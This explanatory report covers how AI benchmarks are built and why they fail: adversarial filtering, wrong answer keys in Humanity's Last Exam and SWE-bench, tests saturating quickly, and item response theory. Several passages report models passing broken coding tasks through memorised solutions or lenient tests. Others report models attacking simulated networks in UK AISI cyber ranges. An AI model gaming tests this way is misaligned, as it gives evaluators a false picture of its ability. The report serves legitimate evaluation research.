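The simplest remedy is to use some models for filtering and others for the comparison. Phang and colleagues advise against using the adversary to measure a filtered test's difficulty, and Li recommends reporting panel members and models related to them separately. If the adversary has to be included, having it answer the questions again removes the effect of chance failures but not of its lasting weaknesses. In the example, this would raise the adversary's score from 0% to 39%, still 33 points below an equally able model. An evaluator who measures progress from the adversary's score may therefore report a large improvement when there has been none.

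Evaluators can also add unfiltered questions. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, contains 437 questions filtered with GPT-3 and 380 unfiltered ones, and also reports results for each group separately. Combining the groups into one score reduces the artificial gap between models but doesn't remove it. If the evaluator in the example added 275 random questions from the pool to the 275 filtered ones, the adversary would score about 56% and the equally able model 72.5%, which is half the original gap.

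Test makers can also look for difficult examples without selecting the ones models get wrong on the finished task. *CoverBench* (2024), which tests whether models can check claims against source material, avoided that kind of selection because it would also have collected more wrong labels. Instead, it gave models each claim without its source and kept the examples that at least two models got wrong. Models can't properly check a claim without the source, so a correct answer may just have come from clues in the wording. Scores on the final set were 3 to 7 points lower than on a random set, a smaller drop than adversarial filtering often produces.

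Evaluators can also make questions harder by design. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tests seven models as judges of which of two answers is better. Its first hard set contains the 245 of 2,092 examples that at least one judge got wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that this biases the set against those judges. For a second set, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro add a small flaw to the better answer and some true statements to the worse one. This produced 139 usable pairs without selecting for the judges' mistakes. The two sets also differ in content, with made-up facts accounting for 62% of the planted errors in the first and 28% in the second.

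Bowman and Dahl suggest holding occasional adversarial competitions alongside an ordinary benchmark. People try to fool each model separately, and the model that is hardest to fool wins. Each model then faces questions aimed at its own weaknesses, rather than questions that fooled another model. Bartolo and colleagues' experiment was close to such a competition, since people wrote questions against three models under the same rules. RoBERTa was slightly harder to fool than BERT, but their order on the finished question sets depended on which of the two the questions had been written to fool.

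## How many of the hardest questions have wrong answer keys?

Most audits of Humanity's Last Exam have found wrong or disputed answers in about 15% to 30% of the questions they checked, depending on the subject and on what counts as an error. High error rates are predictable when a test keeps only the questions that models fail. A strong model answers most sound questions correctly, so the filter removes them. But if the answer key is wrong, a correct answer counts as a failure, and the question stays in the test.

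### How filtering concentrates errors

Suppose that 3% of the answers in a pool of 1,000 questions are wrong. This is a realistic rate. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, cite an earlier study that found an average of 3.3% across ten major benchmarks. If e is the share of wrong keys in the pool, a is the share of sound questions the model solves, and the model never matches a wrong key, then after filtering

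share of wrong keys = e / ( e + (1 − e)(1 − a) )

| Sound questions the model solves | Sound questions left | Faulty questions left | Share of wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 485 | 30 | 6% |
| 90% | 97 | 30 | 24% |
| 98% | 19 | 30 | 61% |

The filter doesn't remove any of the 30 faulty questions. Filtering with a stronger model removes more of the sound ones, so the faulty ones make up a larger share of what is left.

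Real models sometimes match a wrong key, by guessing or by making the same mistake as the question's author. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) tested six reward models, which score other models' answers during training. On questions that appeared to have wrong keys, five matched the key about 38% of the time. The sixth matched it 78% of the time, possibly because its training data contained the same errors. If models matched wrong keys 38% of the time, the shares in the last two rows of the table would fall to 16% and 49%.

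The formula also assumes that wrong keys are equally common among easy and hard questions. Authors and reviewers probably make more mistakes on hard ones, which would make the real share higher.

Yuan and colleagues had 12 models answer 23,250 questions about images, collected from 18 benchmarks. All 12 failed the same 695 questions, and human reviewers found that 27.8% of these, or about 193, were defective. Some had wrong answer keys, while others were ambiguous or had answers that the scoring program couldn't reliably recognise.

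If 3% of the pool had wrong keys and no model ever matched one, all 12 models would have failed about 700 such questions. Wrong keys may be rarer in this pool, but each model also answered every question eight times, which gave it many chances to match a wrong key by luck. Yuan and colleagues eventually removed 1,569 defective questions, so at least one model must have matched the key on most of them. It is a warning sign when every model fails a question, but most of the questions that all 12 failed seemed sound.

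### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

HLE's organisers didn't expect reviewers to check each solution in full before the test came out. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a lab that builds AI tools for science, audited the test's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of vetted questions (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

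The organisers responded in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in *Nature*. In their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure would be 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if one dissenting expert were enough to count an answer as disputed. The organisers argue that a single reviewer can miss something important, such as a decades-old paper, and that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and aren't in the literature. Some multiple-choice questions also ask only for the most plausible option.

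These are good reasons to consult several experts and the question's author. But authors have a reason to defend their questions, and an answer that contradicts published research needs more support than its author's word. The true rate of wrong answers in these subjects could therefore be higher than 18%, though FutureHouse's agent may have misread some of the literature.

The organisers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for HLE as a whole. They paid students from top US universities to solve a sample of 200 questions, discussed each apparent error with the student and the question's author, and removed or revised similar questions elsewhere in the test. They then repeated the audit on another 200 questions. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 5 points.

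The estimate is close to the result of a simple calculation. If 3% of the 70,000 attempted submissions had wrong keys, and all of these got past the models, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 that reached reviewers. The match may be a coincidence, since many attempts were revisions of the same question and the reviewers later rejected most of the 13,000.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found a similar rate among HLE physics questions in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. To select questions for testing whether models can spot errors in reasoning, they started with 228, excluded those that had images, were multiple-choice or only required recalling a fact, and closely examined the remaining 99. The official answer was wrong or physically impossible in 16 of the 99 (16%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 25%).

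Yeadon and colleagues also dropped 11 questions during their main study, some of them because they had more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue requires an assumption about the maximum number of load cycles. The official answer assumes 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, so a model can reason correctly and still be marked wrong.

### Revising the whole test

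*HLE-Verified*, by a team mostly from the Chinese company Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 questions. In the first stage, outside experts checked the question, answer and explanation, several models tried to solve each question eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed. In the second stage, two independent teams proposed corrections to the faulty questions, and experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 whose correctness the experts couldn't settle.

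A question passed only if there was positive evidence that it was sound, so the 1,832 questions that weren't among the 668 didn't necessarily have wrong answers. Some of the revisions corrected only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. The table shows results on questions without images. Its last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | HLE, original | HLE, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
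|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Most models gained 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the changed questions, and their ranking stayed the same. Since the overall gain comes entirely from the changed questions, dividing it by the gain on those questions gives their share of the test. For GPT-5.2, this is 9.95 / 38.04, or about 26%, and the figure is the same for most of the other models. So about a quarter of HLE's text-only questions needed a change to the wording or the answer. Some of those changes only fixed formatting, but the 689 unsettled questions probably include more errors.

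The changed questions were also relatively easy for the weaker models. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on them after revision, while its overall score implies only about 24% on the rest. We would expect this gap if many of the changed questions had passed HLE's original filter because their keys were wrong, not because they were difficult. The unsettled questions may also have lowered Grok's score on the rest.

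Models suggested some of the corrections, so a less welcome explanation is that the new key could contain mistakes that many models share. Experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

### Correct answers that fail the test

A correct answer can also be marked wrong because the scoring program doesn't recognise it. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked frontier models' apparent errors on six benchmarks. In one problem, GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The official answer was (√6/18)P, which is equal, but the program gave the model no credit. On three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, the physicists examined 152 apparent failures and attributed only four to the model.

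Programming benchmarks have a similar problem. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects, mostly bugs to fix. A model gets a description of the problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024 after three engineers checked each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second, more thorough audit. It covered 138 tasks that the model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or 82 of them:

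- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One task's tests look for a function called "get_annotation", a name that never appears in the description.
- In 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One description covers a single bug, but its tests also cover two others.
- The remaining 7 had various other problems.

The 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so the first review missed many faults, even with three experts per task. The faults became easy to notice only when models could solve most of the other tasks.

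### Finding the errors

Checking every question with several experts is expensive, so auditors often use models to choose which questions to check. The simplest method is to flag questions where several models agree on an answer that differs from the key. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that this happened on 134 of the 1,500 questions in MMStar, a test of image understanding. But agreement doesn't prove that the key is wrong, because models often share mistakes. In this study, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time.

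Land and Bikel's method also takes the models' ability into account. On a sound question, stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to match the key. If they are less likely to match it, the key is probably wrong. The method checks which of these two patterns better fits each question's results. Across 114 models and seven benchmarks, 95% of the 200 questions it ranked as most suspicious had wrong keys. Simply ranking questions by how often the ten best models disagreed with the key did almost as well, at 91.5%.

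However, GPT-5.4 made the final judgment about which answer keys were wrong, after comparing several other models' assessments. The 95% therefore partly measures whether models agree, and human experts might have reached a different figure. The method is most useful for deciding which keys people should check first.

### Checking only the failures

Auditors who check only the questions a model fails tend to push its score too high. Suppose a test has 160 sound questions and 40 ambiguous ones. A model solves 75% of the sound questions and chooses the intended reading on half of the ambiguous ones. It scores 140 out of 200, or 70%. Removing all 40 ambiguous questions gives the right result, 75%. But if the auditors look only at the model's failures, they remove the 20 ambiguous questions it got wrong and keep the 20 it got right, which raises its score to 140 out of 180, or 78%.

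To save experts' time, Ansari and colleagues audited only the HLE physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs. After they removed the faulty ones, 116 of the 202 questions remained, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The model had about 96 correct answers before the removal and about 91 after, so the whole increase came from removing questions.

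Many of the removed questions were probably faulty, but 43% of the test is a large share to remove. Yeadon and colleagues found wrong answers for only 16% of their 99 questions. The studies selected questions differently, and Ansari and colleagues also counted missing assumptions and ambiguity as faults. But even counting the 11 questions that Yeadon and colleagues dropped as faulty would raise their share only to 27%. The 78.7% is therefore best read as an optimistic estimate.

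This kind of audit can also favour the model whose failures the auditors checked, just as adversarial filtering puts the adversary at a disadvantage. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 were almost tied on the original physics questions, and GPT-5.6-Sol led by 3 points after the audit. That lead is only three or four questions, so it could be due to chance.

The same study has stronger evidence from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the physics of materials, because the auditors didn't check only the problems that one model got wrong. They repaired 29 problems, for example by adding a missing condition, and removed only one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Repairing problems keeps more of the original test than removing them, though clarifying a question may also make it easier.

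Looking only at failures also hides tests that are too lenient. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified focused on tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it was bound to find mostly tests that were too strict. OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which it later audited in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated check of the tasks and the models' attempts flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. In 9.4% of all tasks, the most common problem was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass, and fixing those tests would lower scores.

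An unbiased audit needs to include questions that models answer correctly. If checking all of them would cost too much, auditors can check a random sample and use it to estimate how many faulty questions remain.

### The highest score a model can reach

If a share e of a test's keys is wrong and a perfect model matches a wrong key with probability m, its expected score is

ceiling = 1 − e(1 − m)

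If 15.4% of HLE's answer keys are wrong, matching the organisers' disagreement rate, and models never match a wrong key by luck, the highest possible score is about 85%. If all of the 26% of questions that needed changes had wrong keys, it would be 74%. A model that scored 55% on HLE would then have correctly answered between 65% and 74% of the questions with sound keys.

A model that has seen the official solution in training can pass a faulty test, so it can score above the ceiling that faulty tasks would seem to set. On SWE-bench Verified, 82 impossible tasks would limit the score to 83.6%, only slightly above the best published score at the time of the audit, 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a setting that the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting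 from a later version of the software.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, whether through lenient tests, memorised solutions or lucky guesses about what the tests required. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

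## How long does a harder test stay useful?

Several of the hardest recent tests went from scores near zero to near the maximum in less than two years, and one did so in about five months, at least under favourable test conditions. Evaluators can compare models well only while scores lie between these extremes, because models that all score near zero are as hard to tell apart as models that all score near 100%. A very low score can still matter for safety, as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

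### Three versions of ARC-AGI

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require reasoning but no specialist knowledge. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states that two people who tried the private puzzles of version 1 scored 97% and 98%.

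The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, announced version 2 in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which also reported o3's success on version 1. The foundation kept the format but looked for puzzles that were harder for models and still easy for people. Between 2 and 10 members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two people solved every puzzle in the finished test. So some ordinary people can solve each puzzle, though a typical person might not solve them all.

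Version 3, from March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with turn-based games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. The score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with the median among the people who completed that level, so a model that wins by trying everything gets little credit.

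| Date | Version and setup | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 2 | o3 | 3% |
| December 2025 | 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| November 2026 | 2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| March 2026 | 3, standard | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| September 2026 | 3, standard | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November 2026 | 3, standard | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | 3, standard | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
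| September 2026 | 3, adapted | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | 3, adapted | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The o3 score comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025), and the December 2025 score comes from ARC Prize. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) gives the launch score for version 3. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the Fable 5.2 score.

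For its first few months, ARC-AGI-3 was too hard to be useful for comparing models. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models. By September, GPT-6 Astra had an almost perfect score in an adapted setup.

The two setups differ in what a model can remember. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one uses features designed by the model's developer, which preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup and between 96.7% and 99.9% in the adapted one, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. The model and the games were the same, so most of the remaining difficulty for GPT-6 Astra came from having to work from its own notes.

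OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from the more favourable setup, but ARC Prize's own tests support the finding, and ARC Prize now publishes both results. ARC Prize defends the standard setup because it puts every company's model under the same conditions.

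Whether version 3 is saturated therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to know. It is saturated as a test of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do with its usual memory, but scores can still rise when models are compared under identical conditions. Some of Fable 5.2's 9-point lead in that comparison may come from taking better notes.

ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models, even after models learned to finish the games. But GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so a perfect score is well above what most people achieve.

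### FrontierMath and problems nobody has solved

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems written by expert mathematicians for Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a base set of 300 problems in three tiers and an expansion of 50 exceptionally difficult ones, called Tier 4. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. The mathematicians who wrote the problems know the answers, and Epoch AI keeps most of the problems private.

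In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 Tier 4 problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see 28 of the problems and their solutions, but this access doesn't seem to have helped much. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems, and five of them were among the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see.

By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% on Tier 4 of a revised version of FrontierMath and 87% on the lower tiers (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*). Epoch AI had added the Tier 4 problems because they were exceptionally difficult, but they were no longer noticeably harder for this model than the rest.

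GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4, 13 points behind Fable 5, but that gap is weak evidence of a real difference on so few problems. The reference site systems-analysis.ru counts 43 problems in the revised tier. Two are public, which leaves 41 for the main score. By the simple formula for independent scores, Fable 5's lead is only 1.5 standard errors. Fable 5 was also about five problems short of a perfect score, so Tier 4 could measure little further improvement in its successors.

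By then, Epoch AI had begun to collect unsolved problems in its *FrontierMath* collection of open problems. These have no answer key, but a program called a verifier can check a proposed solution. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Nobody had found one, but a computer can quickly check a candidate by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. In August 2026, Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI after a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution by three people and Claude.

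Many open problems ask for a proof, and a short program can't check an ordinary written proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark that instead uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of the 1,217 problems posed by Paul Erdős, 652 of which were unsolved. For the benchmark, he chose 68 unsolved problems that he considered both important and difficult. The accompanying paper, *FrontierMath Erdős*, argues that open problems are useful because no complete solution exists for a model to copy, and because solving one directly shows that AI can advance a field.

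In September 2026, five models each got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. The 95% Wilson intervals are 0.8% to 10% for GPT-6 Astra and 0% to 5.3% for each of the others. Because these intervals overlap, the result barely distinguishes GPT-6 Astra from the other four models, and it can't rank those four.

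Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts and larger budgets, which brought its total to five problems solved at a cost of more than $220,000. It solved two of the five on every attempt, while all 172 attempts on other problems failed, so most of its failures were probably not bad luck. These results predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so they don't show what current models can do.

A failure also doesn't prove that a model couldn't find the mathematics. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points in a plane, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Much of that was groundwork that a written proof can cite. A model might have the right idea but run out of money before it can write it in Lean.

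### The UK's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks. It began with questions in a chat window and moved on to exercises that each test one hacking skill. No model could complete its expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

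AISI had meanwhile built "ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model must complete a long chain of steps. The first, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also counted the steps each model completed, so it could compare models that never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

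A newer version of Mythos Preview soon finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the other range, an industrial network called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 (AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*).

Both ranges had built-in weaknesses and no active defenders. AISI therefore spent five months with the security firm SpecterOps on a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

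The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no one was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. But GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on the same range, so it wasn't trivially easy.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

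These two models have indistinguishable success rates but differ in time and cost. Measuring effort is one way to keep a test useful once models always pass it, although it won't show whether either model could beat a better-defended network.

Some cyber tests still have harder tasks left to solve. *FrontierCyber*, from the security company Irregular, uses real software and devices with their normal defences and no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but solved none in the top "Elite" category. It scored higher on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the labels don't fully match what is difficult for a model.

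### What safety decisions need from a test

To argue that a new model can't break into a well-defended network, a developer can use a test that a model with that skill would almost certainly pass. If the new model fails, that is evidence that it lacks the skill. A saturated test can't support this argument, because a model that passes everything has at least the skill being tested, and the scores don't show how much further its ability extends.

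In April 2026, after Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones, AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Results from Zero Energy later allowed a stronger conclusion about OpenAI's models. AISI said the results support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of the models' hacking ability. Since Zero Energy has no active defenders, its results don't show how the models would do against people trying to stop them.

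A low score supports a safety claim only if the test is close in difficulty to the danger in question. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy on every attempt, but that isn't evidence that it couldn't attack an easier target. An earlier model, GPT-5.5, had already finished The Last Ones, which is easier, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The model must also have failed because it lacked the skill being tested. Mythos Preview's first version couldn't finish Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI pointed out that this result gave little information about the model's ability to attack the equipment.

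Limiting how much text a model can write can also make its score misleadingly low. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models succeed more often when they can write more tokens (word fragments). On its single-skill exercises, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them with older models. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't estimate the length of task at which they begin to fail. Because the limit understates what the models can do, these scores are poor evidence that a model lacks a skill.

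Even a well-founded low score can go out of date quickly. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in AISI's April 2026 report and finished it in the May report, with no new model release in between. Zero Energy took five months to build, and both Astra models then beat it. Evaluators who start building a harder test only after models beat the current one may have no informative test when the next model arrives.

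*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that US agencies had until August 1, 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models, at a time when many public cyber tests were losing their value. David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, told Axios that his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). Armadin, which sells AI-driven security testing, had used extra training and human expertise, so his claim doesn't show that ordinary models could have done the same.

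### Are expert question writers the bottleneck?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the people who can write and check sufficiently hard questions are the scarce resource in AI evaluation. They treat a model's score as its true quality plus a bias and some noise, and divide the noise by the benchmark's validity, B. A benchmark with low validity therefore gives noisy scores. They define validity as

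B = Σ w × φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where the sum runs over all the items. For each item, w is its weight, θ its difficulty, and z the degree to which models have already seen it or trained for it. The ability of the best models is c. The function φ is largest when difficulty and ability are equal, and falls off on both sides. An item that is far too easy or far too hard therefore adds almost nothing.

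Esposito and Zhang don't specify φ, but a simple choice, exp(−(θ − c)²), shows how the formula works. For a test with 80 items of difficulty 1 and 20 of difficulty 3, all unseen and equally weighted, B is about 80 when the best models have ability 1. At ability 3 it is about 21, nearly all of it from the 20 hard items. At ability 5 it is below 0.4, and the noise is about 220 times what it was at ability 1.

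B stays high only if someone keeps adding items near the models' current ability. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of such items rises faster and faster with difficulty, because few people have both deep expertise and an understanding of how models fail. They argue that hiring many less expert writers wouldn't help, since those writers would mostly produce easy and medium questions. They also expect companies to spend too little on benchmarks, because much of the benefit goes to others.

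Their evidence is pay data for more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance on the platform micro1. On average, these professionals earned 15% to 25% more per hour there than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. The data show that harder work pays better, but not how few people can do it or that costs rise ever faster with difficulty. The tasks were AI training and evaluation work in general, and micro1 supplies such experts as a business.

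ARC-AGI-3 is a partial counterexample. Members of the public could play its games without professional knowledge, but the best models scored below 1% at first. Designers who know what models are bad at can evidently write hard items without being leading specialists in law or medicine. But they may be running out of such weaknesses to test, now that GPT-6 Astra needs fewer actions than the typical successful player.

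Open problems are a more serious challenge to the argument. Mathematics already has a large supply of them, nobody has to know the answers, and a program can check the solutions. Humanity's Last Exam needed nearly 1,000 contributors, whereas one mathematician chose all 68 problems for FrontierMath Erdős. The problems can also be public at first, because they have no solutions to leak. Once someone publishes a solution, Epoch AI can exclude that problem when comparing newer models.

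Experts still have to decide which problems matter, and their judgement can change. The first problem that AI solved in Epoch AI's collection of open problems was a conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, Brian thought a solution would be publishable in a specialist journal. Epoch AI later removed the problem because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough. It removed two others because their verifiers might not recognise correct solutions, and another because any counterexample might be too large for the verifier to check.

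Epoch AI says its main cost is paying mathematicians, because the problems and verifiers take so much work. It sells access to the verifiers to help fund the collection, but OpenAI was the only buyer it listed. The project also depends on a grant, which fits Esposito and Zhang's point about underinvestment.

When a machine can't check the answers, experts have to do all the grading. First Proof, a project run by leading mathematicians, gave AI systems ten research problems and asked for ordinary written proofs. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that paid experts met at Harvard for two days in June 2026 to grade them. One organiser, Lauren Williams, called grading AI-written proofs "a painful, thankless task". The best system got six or seven problems right, depending on how strictly the graders treated small flaws.

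Esposito and Zhang's argument is therefore most convincing in fields such as law and medicine, where often only an expert can judge an answer. It is weaker where a computer can check the result. Like an open problem, Zero Energy had no planted solution, but its builders could still tell whether a model had taken over the network. They didn't have to write an answer key, but building a worthwhile test still took five months and a team of security specialists.

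## What does it mean to calibrate the difficulty of a test?

Calibrating a test means estimating how hard each item is and using those estimates when scoring models. If the calibration is sound, adding harder items lowers a model's accuracy but leaves the estimate of its ability unchanged. The calibration error reported for HLE is a separate measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

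### The one-parameter model

Item response theory (IRT) places models and items on a single scale. Each model has an ability, θ, and each item has a difficulty, b. Esposito and Zhang wrote θ for difficulty, but in IRT it normally stands for ability. In the simplest version, the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between the two:

p = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−(θ − b)) )

Here p is the probability that the language model answers the item correctly. Statisticians call this the Rasch model, or the one-parameter model, because each item has only one parameter, its difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. It is 73% when ability is 1 higher, 88% when ability is 2 higher, and 27% when ability is 1 lower.

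A model of ability 2 therefore scores 88% on items of difficulty 0 and 27% on items of difficulty 3. If a test has 100 of the easy items and evaluators add 100 of the hard ones, the model's accuracy drops from 88% to 57%, although its ability is still 2. An evaluator who knows the difficulties can work out that ability from 88 right answers on the easy items, 27 on the hard items, or 115 on all 200.

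Comparisons between models don't depend on difficulty either. A second model, of ability 1, scores 73% on the easy items and 12% on the hard ones. On an easy item, the odds of a right answer, p / (1 − p), are 7.4 for the first model and 2.7 for the second. On a hard item, they are 0.37 and 0.14. In both cases the first model's odds are 2.7 times as high. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, explains that this constant ratio lets evaluators compare models that took different items, provided the Rasch model fits the data.

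The numbers on the scale work like degrees Celsius. The difference between two abilities is meaningful, but the zero point is arbitrary, so a model of ability 2 isn't twice as able as a model of ability 1.

### Estimating difficulty, then ability

Evaluators begin with a table showing which of many models answered which items correctly. They have to estimate the models' abilities and the items' difficulties together, since a low score could mean a weak model or hard items. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) alternates between the two. It holds the item estimates fixed and finds the abilities that best explain the answers, then holds the abilities fixed and updates the item estimates, repeating until the estimates barely change. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities of correct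 answers unchanged, so evaluators also have to choose a zero point, often the average ability of the calibration models.

Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, use a shortcut that shows roughly what the estimates mean. If a share s of the calibration models solves an item, they set its difficulty to

b = ln( (1 − s) / s )

An item that 80% of the models solve gets a difficulty of −1.4, and one that 20% solve gets +1.4.

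In the second phase, evaluators keep the item estimates fixed and give some or all of the items to a new model. They then find the ability that makes the new model's answers most likely. Under the one-parameter model, this is the ability at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number.

If a new model answers every question correctly, no single ability estimate fits its answers best, because a higher estimate always fits better. Evaluators usually handle this by assuming that extreme abilities are rare, but then the estimate depends partly on that assumption. Calibration also can't distinguish between models that all get full marks on the same questions.

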